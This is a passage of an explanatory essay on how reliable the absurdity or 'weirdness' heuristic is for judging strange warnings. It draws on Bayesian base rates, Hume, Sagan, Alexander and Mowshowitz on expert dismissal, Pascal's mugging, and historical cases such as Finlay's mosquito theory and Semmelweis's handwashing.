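# How reliable is the weirdness heuristic for judging unusual risk claims?

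## What is the weirdness heuristic, and what would make it reliable?

The weirdness heuristic is the rule of thumb of treating claims that sound bizarre as false or not worth examining. Doctors in Havana followed it on August 14, 1881, when their colleague Carlos Finlay proposed to the city's academy of sciences that a mosquito carried yellow fever. The academy tabled his paper without discussion, and the theory earned him the nickname "mosquito doctor", according to *Pasteur of the Americas* (1975), a magazine profile of Finlay. In 1900 a board of United States Army doctors tested the idea with mosquitoes hatched from eggs he had given them and found that he was right, according to PBS's *Carlos Finlay (1833-1915)*.

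Writers on the subject mostly call the weirdness heuristic the absurdity heuristic, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, did in his 2007 blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. Astronomers who worry about asteroid impacts call the snickering they meet "the giggle factor", according to *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* in the Los Angeles Times.

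A warning is a claim that an activity, substance, technology or event will cause harm unless somebody acts. A strange claim clashes with what its hearers consider normal or possible, whether or not it is improbable on the full evidence. Finlay's theory that mosquitoes spread yellow fever was both a warning and a strange claim. By 1895 he was telling an international congress that health officials should isolate patients, fumigate houses and exterminate mosquitoes, but nobody acted on his advice.

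### Judging by resemblance

In psychology, a heuristic is a shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described a shortcut called representativeness. People judging how likely a thing is to belong to a class tend to ask how closely it resembles a typical member. When they hear about Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, they judge how likely he is to be a librarian by how well he fits the stereotype, and ignore the fact that farmers far outnumber librarians. Tversky and Kahneman thought such shortcuts were quite useful in general, and compared them to judging distance by clarity. Distant objects do look hazier, so the rule mostly works, but on a misty day it makes everything seem farther away than it is.

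Yudkowsky treats the absurdity heuristic as the opposite of representativeness, with people judging an event less probable the less it resembles what a process typically produces. On this basis, people rightly disbelieve that an egg could unscramble itself or that water could flow uphill. He also suspects, without offering data, that people react more sharply when an absurdity would spoil a plan or hint at cheating. For example, they might shrug off "I saw a little blue man yesterday" but react with hostility to a promise that the little blue man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for their wallet. If he is right, warnings should provoke this sharper reaction disproportionately often, because nearly every warning asks people to spend money or change their plans.

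He grants that the rule is usually sound, and he names three circumstances in which it turns into a bias:

1. Hearers know the underlying law and go by the surface anyway. Most things fall, but a person who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation. Yudkowsky's historical case is Lee de Forest, whose accusers in 1913 charged him with fraud for selling stock in a radio telephone company. They called "absurd" his statements that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.
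2. Hearers have abstract evidence of some other kind, such as statistics, and the oddness of the conclusion keeps them from using it. His example is the research that he reads as finding no net benefit from additional spending on medicine, which people reject because everyone knows that medicine cures.
3. The surface regularities themselves do not last. Over fifty years, what counts as normal changes so much that a clash with today's normality is weak evidence about the future. He goes so far as to claim that on forecasts the heuristic has done worse than "I don't know".

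The third circumstance does not mean that anything can happen. Yudkowsky points out that none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. One of his readers objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that Einstein repaired it by counting mass as energy. Deep regularities last longer than surface ones, so a conflict with a deep one is much stronger evidence that a claim is false.

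This account explains how the heuristic goes wrong but not how often. To estimate that, we need to define more clearly what hearers are reacting to and then count the cases where the heuristic fails.

### What exactly sounds strange

A hearer can find three things strange: the claim itself (content strangeness), the person making it (source strangeness), and the group that person belongs to (community strangeness). In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) distinguish content from source. They argue that people guard against misinformation partly by asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and partly by asking whether the message fits what they already believe. A drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner fails both checks. Community strangeness extends the check on the speaker to the speaker's group, including its jargon, its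 customs and any suspicion that it is a high-control group (popularly, a "cult"), meaning one that isolates, exploits or coerces its members.

At first, Finlay failed only the check on content. His colleagues respected him highly, and *Pasteur of the Americas* explains the tabling of his paper as an attempt to spare him embarrassment. The strangeness of his theory then damaged his reputation, and according to PBS, people came to call him a "crank" and a "crazy old man".

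Doubts about a speaker should lower our belief in a claim less than they usually do. *Extraordinary claims*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and reasoning, gives the example of a man who offers to rent out his apartment in New York. He may be running a scam, so his word is weak evidence that he owns the place, but owning an apartment in New York is ordinary, and ordinary paperwork would settle the matter. An odd or untrustworthy messenger usually, at worst, leaves a claim as likely as it was before he made it. People also form these doubts quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made with no time limit. This shows that a longer look adds little to a first impression of a face, but not that either impression is accurate.

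Even when doubt rests on a claim's content, finding the claim strange is different from judging it improbable on the evidence. Sperber and colleagues argue that people cannot check a new claim against everything they believe, so they check it against the few beliefs that come to mind while they work out what the speaker means, and any of those may be wrong. A claim can therefore seem strange because it fits poorly with a small sample of a person's beliefs. *Belief revision and incongruity* (2023), a study of how jokes work, distinguishes incongruous behavior, such as drinking the water from a finger bowl, from absurd behavior, such as carrying an elephant in a four-seat car. Somebody might well do the first, while the second is impossible, but an observer who notes only surprise will not distinguish them.

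Arbital gives two properties that make a claim improbable before any evidence comes in: elaborate detail that nothing yet supports, and conflict with deep generalizations about how the world works. Other properties, such as huge consequences, expensive remedies and a small number of believers, make a claim sound extreme but have no bearing on its probability. Arbital's example is global warming, judged as if nobody had yet looked at the temperature record. Carbon dioxide traps heat, so adding a great deal of it should warm the planet. That is an ordinary inference from well-measured behavior, and it holds however costly the result would be. The distinction matters for the weirdness heuristic because serious warnings typically involve huge consequences and expensive remedies.

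When Carlos Finlay proposed in 1881 that a mosquito passes a disease from one person to another, his claim contradicted medical opinion, as he said himself when he presented the paper, but no law of nature. There was still a good reason to withhold belief. Finlay went on to carry out 102 experimental inoculations on volunteers, and George Sternberg, later Surgeon General of the United States Army, objected that he had never isolated his subjects well enough to rule out infection from another source. University of Virginia's *Carlos Juan Finlay (1833-1915)* calls this an essential critique, and Finlay had conceded much the same in his original paper. Researchers could use Sternberg's objection to decide what experiment to run next, which they could not do with the mockery of Finlay as the "mosquito doctor".

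The heuristic also has two uses, which its usual wording doesn't distinguish. People use strangeness to screen claims, deciding which to examine first, and to reach verdicts, deciding which are false. The army doctors of 1900 used it to screen. They spent most of the summer on a bacillus that two other American physicians had named as the cause of yellow fever, and turned to Finlay's theory only after finding that the bacillus was a common contaminant. His theory had waited nineteen years, but they had not ruled it out. The other members of the Havana board of experts came closer to a verdict. In December 1900, after the first good experimental case, Walter Reed, who led the army team, wrote that they all still considered the theory "a wild one". In practice, screening has the same effect as a verdict if nobody ever returns to the claims that were set aside.

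### Counting hits and misses

A warning has four possible outcomes: a true warning is heeded or missed (wrongly dismissed), and a false alarm is believed or dismissed. A warning is vindicated if later evidence that the relevant experts accept shows the danger to be real, and debunked if that evidence shows it to be absent or negligible. Finlay's story is one missed warning. Neither it nor any collection of such stories can show how many foolish papers the academy rightly set aside.

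Judging a claim by a sign such as its weirdness requires two numbers, a base rate and a likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that are true, and it depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. The likelihood ratio is how often the sign appears among true claims divided by how often it appears among false ones. A ratio above 1 means the sign is evidence for the claim, a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against, and a ratio of 1 means it is no evidence either way. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret test results, and *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains the method to eye specialists.

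Bayes' rule combines the two numbers, and it is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one true case for every four false ones, or 20 percent. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, starts from a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. This raises the odds of being sick from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3 in 7, or about 43 percent.

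People do not reason this way unaided. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. Half believed that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed the reverse. Because the likelihood ratio for any given sketch is the same in both groups, the odds of "engineer" should have been (7/3)², or 5.44, times higher in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. Even a sketch written to be uninformative led people to say 50 percent, when the right answers were 70 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second. With no sketch at all, they used the base rates correctly. Strangeness is far more vivid than anything in those sketches, so it would be surprising if it did not also lead people to neglect base rates.

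Suppose that 20 out of 100 warnings are true, and that 40 percent of the true warnings and 80 percent of the false ones sound strange. A listener who follows the weirdness heuristic dismisses every warning that sounds strange and heeds the rest.

| | Sounds strange, dismissed | Sounds ordinary, heeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warning | 8 (missed) | 12 | 20 |
| False alarm | 64 | 16 (believed) | 80 |
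| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Of the 72 strange warnings, 8 are true, or 11 percent. Of the 28 ordinary-sounding ones, 12 are true, or 43 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same figures. True warnings sound strange 40 percent of the time and false ones 80 percent, so strangeness has a likelihood ratio of one half, which lowers the odds that a warning is true from 1:4 to 1:8. Sounding ordinary has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, the same as the medical test above.

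A listener who dismisses every strange warning is right 89 percent of the time. That is only 9 points better than dismissing warnings at random, which would be right 80 percent of the time because most warnings are false. He also misses 8 of the 20 real dangers.

The same rule works fairly well for deciding which warnings to investigate first. If the listener has time to look into only 28 warnings and picks the ordinary-sounding ones, he finds 12 real dangers, compared with five or six if he picked at random. The rule misleads him only if he then assumes the other 72 warnings are false.

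Lowering the base rate makes the problem starker. Suppose only 2 warnings in 100 are true and everything else stays the same. A strange warning now has about a 1 percent chance of being true, so a listener who dismisses every strange warning is right about 99 percent of the time. He still misses 40 percent of the real dangers. That share depends only on how often true warnings sound strange, so the rule's overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. If only 1 in 20 true warnings sounded strange, the rule would be both accurate and fairly safe. We can learn only from the historical record whether the real figure is nearer 1 in 20 or 8 in 20.

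Being too sure that a claim is false also reduces accuracy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post supposed that calling a claim absurd means giving it a 1 percent chance, and that one in ten such claims turns out to be true. Across ten such claims, someone who says 1 percent each time loses a factor of ten in accuracy on the true claim, compared with someone who says 10 percent, and gains a factor of only about 2.4 on the nine false ones combined.

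So far, the analysis has not included how much harm each kind of error does. A rule that is usually right can still be unsafe to rely on if its errors are harmful enough. In the first version of the example, dismissing all 72 strange warnings spares the listener 64 false alarms and exposes him to 8 real dangers. If missing a danger does more than eight times the harm of acting on a false alarm, he would have done better to heed all 72 warnings, even though dismissing them was right 89 percent of the time.

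## When is it reasonable to dismiss a claim because it sounds strange?

The weirdness heuristic works best against a claim that conflicts with everything else we know and rests only on someone's word. The philosopher David Hume explained why in *Of Miracles* (1748). We believe witnesses because, in our experience, people usually tell the truth and get things right. But we have far more uniform experience that the dead do not come back to life. When someone claims to have seen a dead man revived, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be an even greater miracle.

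Bayes' rule gives the same test. For an event E and a report R, a listener should think the event more likely than not only when

P(E) × P(R given E) > P(not E) × P(R given not E)

The left side is the chance that the event happens and somebody reports it. The right side is the chance that it doesn't happen and somebody reports it anyway.

The American astronomer Carl Sagan turned the idea into a slogan in 1979: "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that people now apply the word to any idea the majority dislikes. A claim can be defined as extraordinary to the extent that its prior odds are low, and evidence as extraordinary to the extent that its likelihood ratio is high. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the evidence must be 1,000 times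 likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false just to bring the odds to even.

Deming traces the rule back through the French mathematician Laplace, who imagined an urn holding a million balls, one black and the rest white. Suppose a witness names the color correctly 99 times in 100, and he reports that somebody drew the black ball. In a million draws he will see about one black ball, but he will mistake about 10,000 white balls for black. Only about one in 10,000 of his reports of a black ball is therefore true, although he is an excellent witness by ordinary standards. For such a report to be more likely true than false, he would have to mistake white for black less than once in a million draws.

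Hume adds that people enjoy telling and hearing marvelous stories because surprise and wonder are pleasant, so we should expect many false strange claims. This is why travelers' tales of sea monsters do so well. He compares these stories to village gossip about marriages, which starts whenever two young people of equal rank meet twice, and which no sensible person believes without better evidence. In the terms above, a good story has a high P(R given not E), because people will repeat it whether or not it is true. The same is probably true of some frightening stories, although Hume doesn't discuss them.

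### Strange to whom?

The calculation is only as good as the prior odds, which have to come from relevant experience. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. He thinks the prince "reasoned justly" in demanding very strong testimony, even though the reports were true. But he adds in a note that the prince had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, and so could not be certain what happened to it there. The prince was entitled to doubt the reports, but not to rule them out. People who hear a warning about a new substance or machine are often in his position, because nobody has yet observed the conditions the warning describes.

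Deming draws the line more strictly. He calls a claim extraordinary only if a great many observations show the exact opposite. Millions of people have watched stones fall, so a report of a stone hanging in the air is extraordinary. A claim that somebody can build a flying machine is not extraordinary, because stones have no engines or wings. This usefully corrects people who call anything new "extraordinary", but Deming takes it too far. He argues that if even one condition of an experiment changes, earlier failures don't count at all against a later success. No two situations are identical, so on that standard nobody could learn anything from the past. Earlier failures under similar conditions should lower the odds of success, and the more similar the conditions, the more they should lower them.

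He also treats extraordinary evidence as a very large number of observations, so that a million falling stones would require a million and one floating ones to counter them. But the weight of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, so one careful experiment that could hardly have produced its result by mistake can outweigh thousands of casual reports.

Strangeness is also a poor reason to dismiss a claim once the ordinary explanations have failed. In *The Burden of Skepticism*, Sagan (1987) describes how British astronomers in 1967 found a radio source that pulsed with a period constant to ten significant figures. They first thought it might be a message or navigation beacon from another civilization, and jokingly labeled it LGM-1, for Little Green Men. It was a pulsar, a star that has shrunk to the size of a city, which Sagan considered at least as bizarre as an interstellar beacon. Any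 explanation of the pulses was going to be strange, so the astronomers could not choose one by how normal it sounded. They kept quiet and went on investigating. A few years earlier, Soviet scientists had held a press conference to announce that a varying radio source called CTA-102 was an alien civilization, but it turned out to be a quasar.

### Everyone stops somewhere

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gives a more general defense of the heuristic in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. After he made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, a reader worried that he was relying on absurdity instead of an argument. Alexander replied that every argument eventually relies on absurdity. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis can't build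 ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he then researched Saudi construction costs, he would be assuming that they have no amazing secret technology. At some point he has to dismiss the alternative as too silly to consider.

In public, he suggests stopping at the first level the audience accepts. Nobody reading his post thought Neom was a good idea, so he could just point at it. This is useless when people disagree. As a young man he read a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception and went looking for rebuttals, but found only skeptics who laughed at the idea.

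Alexander is right that nobody can avoid absurdity judgments altogether, but the third one is still better than the first, because each step replaces a vague impression with a narrower assumption that is easier to check. "That building is ridiculous" is a reaction to a picture, while "no country can build at a tenth of everyone else's price" can be checked against the many prices available.

Alexander admits he has only a "mediocre answer" to the question of when to stop while thinking alone. Part of it is to make predictions and keep score. If a third of the things you give a 1 percent chance actually happen, you are dismissing things too early. Another part is to ask why the claim came up at all. You can dismiss a claim that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nobody had a reason to suggest that number. But anyone who calls Neom impossible has to explain why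 the Saudi government was planning to spend $500 billion on it. Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac king and people who are afraid to contradict him. This is Hume's test again, because it depends on how likely somebody would be to make the claim if it were false. Alexander isn't comfortable with it, since it comes close to rejecting an argument because of the motives of the person making it.

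### Arguments too clever to judge

The heuristic also protects people from arguments they can't evaluate. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in *Ages in Chaos*. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, for several more rounds. Alexander stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks, who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, for example, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since some of these convincing theories had to be false, he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

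Alexander points out that ignoring a convincing argument is correct Bayesian reasoning if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones. The argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should keep his prior odds. Alexander thinks that most people are in this position on most subjects. A clever enough politician, businessman or romantic partner could talk them into anything, so they sensibly refuse to be talked into beliefs that sound weird. He suggests that well-educated terrorists may be people who never learned this defense because no argument had ever misled them.

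He acknowledges that this defense has costs. What sounds weird depends on the people around you, and in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work. If everybody refused to listen to strange arguments, nobody would ever discover that something basic was wrong. He is glad that a few people take such arguments seriously, even though he thinks they are more likely than others to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

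Alexander's reasoning also supports less than people tend to take from it. Someone who can't judge an argument should leave his probability where it was, and has no reason to lower it. If he gave a warning a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true before he heard a brilliant argument for it, he should give it the same chance afterwards, which may still be enough to want somebody competent to look into it. The doctors Alexander praises for ignoring exciting new studies can safely do so because other people review those studies and tell them what to conclude.

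### The skeptic and the rock

In an essay on heuristics that almost always work, Alexander considers what happens when people whose job is to investigate claims also use the heuristic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length and disputes it in *Rock is Strong*. One character in Alexander's essay is a skeptic who debunks telepathy, Bigfoot and the like. At first she researches each claim, but after a hundred of them she stops and just insults anyone who says something weird. She is right 99.9 percent of the time, and Alexander says she could be replaced by a rock with "YOUR RIDICULOUS-SOUNDING CONTRARIAN IDEA IS WRONG" written on it. But she was as vicious about fluvoxamine, a drug that some people proposed for Covid, as about everything else, and Alexander thinks she was wrong about that one.

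If only one strange claim in a thousand is true, a skeptic who calls all of them false will be right 99.9 percent of the time. That accuracy reflects only how rare true claims are. She gives the same verdict whether a claim is true or false, so her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence either way. She also misses the one true claim, which is where people needed her judgment.

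The greater danger of an expert who automatically dismisses strange claims is that listeners count her opinion as additional evidence. Alexander imagines somebody who is 99.9 percent sure that a thing won't happen, hears several experts agree, and becomes 99.999 percent sure. That lowers the odds that it will happen from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one hundredth. Suppose ten experts examined the claim independently, and each would miss a real danger half the time. If all ten said there was no danger, the odds would fall to about one in a million. If all ten said "no" automatically, the odds would still be 1 in 1,000. The listener hears ten people say "no" in either case, so to tell the cases apart he has to ask what they looked at and whether any of them has ever said "yes".

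Institutions can also select for this kind of expert. Alexander also describes a queen who rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Her honest volcanologists occasionally tell her that the lava looks odd, and she punishes them when nothing happens. Other volcanologists always tell her that the volcano is not erupting, and she promotes them. After five hundred years they are the only ones left, and when the volcano does erupt it kills everyone. This can happen even if none of the advisers is lazy or dishonest, because the queen only has to judge them by how often they are right over a period too short to include an eruption.

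### Is the rock really that accurate?

Mowshowitz agrees that experts end up copying the rock, but he disagrees with Alexander about almost everything else. He doubts that the skeptic is right 99.9 percent of the time. With one mistake, she would need to have written a thousand columns to reach that figure, which would take ten years at two a week. A skeptic who attacks only telepathy and perpetual motion could have such a record, because those things are physically impossible. But it was physically possible for a Covid drug to work, and he is not sure that she would be right even 90 percent of the time about claims of that kind.

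The accuracy of the heuristic depends on what we count as a strange claim, and people often choose the boundary after they know the answers. Mowshowitz suspects that we also forget the skeptic's mistakes, since everyone afterwards agrees that the idea sounded ridiculous at the time. He adds that the rule "nothing ever changes" is hard to apply to questions such as whether a country of five million people will become a dictatorship in the next ten years. A forecaster who gave every change a probability near zero would get a terrible score as soon as one happened.

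Mowshowitz's other objection is that checking for a danger can itself do harm. Alexander also describes a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz works out that she would see about 160,000 patients in forty years. If she missed three cancers, and one of them was untreatable anyway, she would have had to examine 80,000 people properly for each one she could have saved. Those examinations would have produced false positives, unnecessary treatment and a lot of fear. Similarly, a port that cancels its voyages at every hint of a hurricane may lose more from the cancellations than it would from the hurricanes, especially if forecasters can't really predict them. He makes an exception for dangers that could kill everyone, such as an engineered plague, because he thinks the calculation is very different for them.

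I don't think this justifies the skeptic's dismissal, but it makes her track record less important than whether checking the claim would have been worth the effort.

### When is a look worth the cost?

Let p be the probability that a warning is true, H the harm that people could prevent if they knew it was true, and C the cost of looking into it. Ignoring the warning loses p × H on average. If a look would settle the matter, it is worthwhile when

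p × H > C

Suppose a warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, concerns $100 million in preventable harm, and would cost $10,000 to investigate. The expected preventable harm, p × H, is $100,000, ten times the cost of investigating. The listener should investigate, even though he is 99.9 percent sure he will find nothing. He should dismiss the warning without investigating only if its probability is below C/H, which is 1 in 10,000.

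H has to be preventable harm. If nobody could do anything about a disaster, knowing about it in advance would prevent none of the harm, however terrible it was.

The people I have cited disagree widely about p. In his 1987 essay Sagan guessed that "maybe once in a hundred cases" a new idea turns out to be right. None of these figures comes from a count, and they imply very different thresholds for a $10,000 look:

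| Who | Share of strange claims that are true | Preventable harm that justifies the look |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's skeptic | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| Sagan | 1 in 100 | $1 million |
| Mowshowitz, at least | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |

Real examinations make mistakes, so the rule needs a correction. Suppose the $10,000 examination detects 80 percent of real dangers but also raises a false alarm over 5 percent of harmless ones, and the remedy costs $1 million. On average, the examination prevents $80,000 of harm and leads to about $51,000 of spending on remedies, nearly all of it on harmless cases. After paying for the examination, the listener is about $19,000 ahead, so it is still narrowly worth doing.

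If the remedy costs $10 million, the listener should not act on a positive result, because the chance that the danger is real is still only about 1.6 percent. The $10,000 spent on the look is then wasted. But if the rules or public pressure force him to buy the remedy anyway, he loses more than $400,000 on average. Mowshowitz has this situation in mind when he says that some warnings have negative value. The better response is usually a second, more careful look, or a rule that lets people wait after an uncertain result, since either one removes the loss without keeping anyone uninformed.

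### Ten thousand warnings, and larger and larger harms

The rule looks generous when there is only one warning. Examining ten thousand like it would cost $100 million, as much as one of the disasters. If the probabilities are right, this is still worthwhile, because about ten of the warnings are true and they concern $1 billion in preventable harm. But nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance by listening to a strange claim. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the warnings are probably all false, and the listener has spent $100 million to prevent an average of $10 million in harm.

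He may not have $100 million in any case. Someone with $1 million can examine 100 of the 10,000 warnings, and he should start with those for which p × H / C is highest. A warning's strangeness should lower p, the probability that it is true. In the previous section's example of 100 warnings, strange warnings were less likely to be true than ordinary-sounding ones. If true warnings are rare, the same figures imply that strange ones are about one sixth as likely to be true. A strange warning then deserves the same priority as an ordinary-sounding one if it concerns six times as much preventable harm and costs the same to check.

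Ranking warnings by probability times harm (p × H) invites people to exaggerate H. Yudkowsky described the extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, it is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and with four it is far larger still. The threat takes only a moment to say, so the number of victims can grow far faster than any reasonable listener's disbelief, and p × H then favors paying the five dollars.

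Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal considers repayment much less likely, since he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

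In "Pascal's Mugging," Pascal loses his wallet because he names a probability before he hears how much the mugger is promising. His earlier answer was better. The size of a claimed harm is part of the claim, so a listener who has only the claimant's word for it should become more doubtful as the claimed harm grows. If the listener's probability p falls at least as fast as the harm H rises, the expected harm p × H stops growing and the claimant gains nothing by exaggerating.

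This discount should apply only to large harms that have no support except the word of the person describing them. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers a claim's probability according to how many people's fates would depend on the listener if it were true. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalize claims that are probable enough to take seriously. An inspector who warns that a dam may fail above a city of a million people should not lose credibility because the city is large, since anyone can look up its population.

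Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution in 2007, but he suspected that he was reluctant to pay partly because of an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". That instinct is sound because someone without magic powers is about as likely to make such an easy threat as someone with them. Hearing the threat is therefore almost no evidence that the speaker has magic powers. One of his readers observed that if he let such threats govern his decisions, anyone could control him by making up a big enough number.

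Checking a claim is also safer than paying the mugger. Pascal never asks for a demonstration, such as producing one coin, which someone who can grant 1,000 quadrillion happy days could presumably do. A person who follows the rule for when to look risks only C for each claim, while acting directly on p × H means risking whatever the mugger asks for.

Not every warning about a huge disaster is a mugging. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the term requires both very high stakes and very small probabilities, but people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes. The boundary can be hard to see. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic, and robs a descendant of Pascal who also maximizes expected utility. To tell a mugging from a serious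 warning, we have to estimate the probability, which we can't infer from the size of the stakes.

### Screening and verdict

When screening claims, it is reasonable to give strange ones lower priority, by an amount that depends on how much rarer true claims are among them. Strangeness alone shouldn't rule a claim out, because a large enough preventable harm can make up for a low probability. A fixed budget for strange claims protects the listener from the ten thousand warnings and from the mugger. He can use it first on the cheapest test that could show a claim to be false, and return to the other claims if new evidence turns up. Alexander also recommends that people occasionally fact-check something they are sure about. If enough people do, somebody will eventually catch the mistakes in beliefs that everyone else considers too obvious to check.

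Organizations can test whether their screening still works. Mowshowitz suggests that the queen work out how often her volcanologists should raise an alarm, and become suspicious if many years pass without one. She could also dump something foul-smelling next to the volcano and see who reports it.

Strangeness alone can justify rejecting a claim when the claim conflicts with a regularity that people have tested very many times in the same conditions, as a perpetual motion machine does. For anything else, someone who hasn't examined the evidence can say that a claim is probably false, but should not treat their failure to investigate as a finding. Sagan made this distinction when a reader accused him of ignoring the evidence that the Earth is six thousand years old. He replied that he had considered the evidence and then rejected it, and he called this "postjudice" rather than prejudice.

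Hume thought that when people attribute a miracle to a new religion, sensible men should reject it "without farther examination", because there had been so many frauds of that kind. That is an argument from a base rate, and it may well have been a good one. But he also describes a false prophet in Paphlagonia, in what is now Turkey, whom educated people laughed at without finding out the facts that would have refuted him. The prophet went on to win followers among Greek philosophers and eminent Romans, and the emperor Marcus Aurelius trusted his prophecies about a military campaign. Hume remarks that by the time the learned want to expose such a fraud, the records and witnesses that could have done it are gone.

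## Which strange warnings turned out to be true?

Experts dismissed Finlay's warning about mosquitoes, which turned out to be true. Doctors, companies or governments also dismissed true warnings about childbed fever, leaded gasoline, the ozone layer, mad cow disease and a radiation machine. Strangeness was never the whole reason. In several of these cases, money, the lack of a known explanation for how the harm happens, or the manner of the person giving the warning also mattered.

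### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s, Vienna's maternity hospital had one clinic where doctors taught medical students and another where midwives trained, and it sent women to each on alternate days. From 1840 through 1846, 98.4 mothers died for every 1,000 births in the doctors' clinic, against 36.2 in the midwives' clinic, according to the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical research. Nearly all of them died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth.

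Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became an assistant in the doctors' clinic in 1846. His colleague Jakob Kolletschka later died after cutting his finger during an autopsy, and the damage in his body resembled the damage in the women who had died in the clinic. Medical students began each day by dissecting corpses and then examined women in labor without washing their hands, while the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying matter from the corpses into the women's bodies, and in May 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients.

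| Maternal deaths per 1,000 births | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1839–1847 (washing from May 1847) | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| 1848, the first full year of washing | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| 1848–1859 | 35.7 | 30.6 |

The hospital's older records also fitted his theory. From 1784 through 1822, when it did no routine autopsies, 12.5 mothers died per 1,000 births. In the ten years after it introduced them, 53.0 died per 1,000.

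Semmelweis's warning that doctors' unwashed hands spread childbed fever seemed strange because nobody had a germ theory of disease (Klingvall, 2025, *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?*). Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. Semmelweis also insisted that childbed fever always had the same cause, decaying animal matter, while doctors of the time thought of a disease as a set of symptoms that many things could cause. Carl Braun, who took over Semmelweis's post, listed 30 causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses at number 28.

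The critics, though, usually said the fall in deaths was due to chance. Levy and Johann Klein, the head of the doctors' clinic, attributed it to natural variation. An 1850 editorial in a Paris medical journal similarly argued that deaths might have fallen after the washing for some other reason. Kadar and Croft (2020), who translated the editorial in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, consider this objection the main reason doctors rejected the theory.

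The first published figures on washing were open to a good objection, because death rates had always varied widely. In December 1847 a colleague reported that washing had cut the death rate from 18 percent to 2.45 percent, a drop that popular accounts still repeat. But the 18 percent came from April and May 1847 alone, and in the three months before that the rate had been between 1 and 4 percent. In 1841 monthly rates ranged from 0.74 percent to 22.55 percent, according to Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*.

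The objection was much weaker against the figures for 1848, when 45 women died in the doctors' clinic, compared with between 238 and 521 in each of the earlier years. A chance epidemic should also have struck both clinics. The hospital had made the clinics exchange wards, and the deaths had moved with the doctors. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, published all this in 1849. The Paris editorial commented on his article, so its writer could have read it there.

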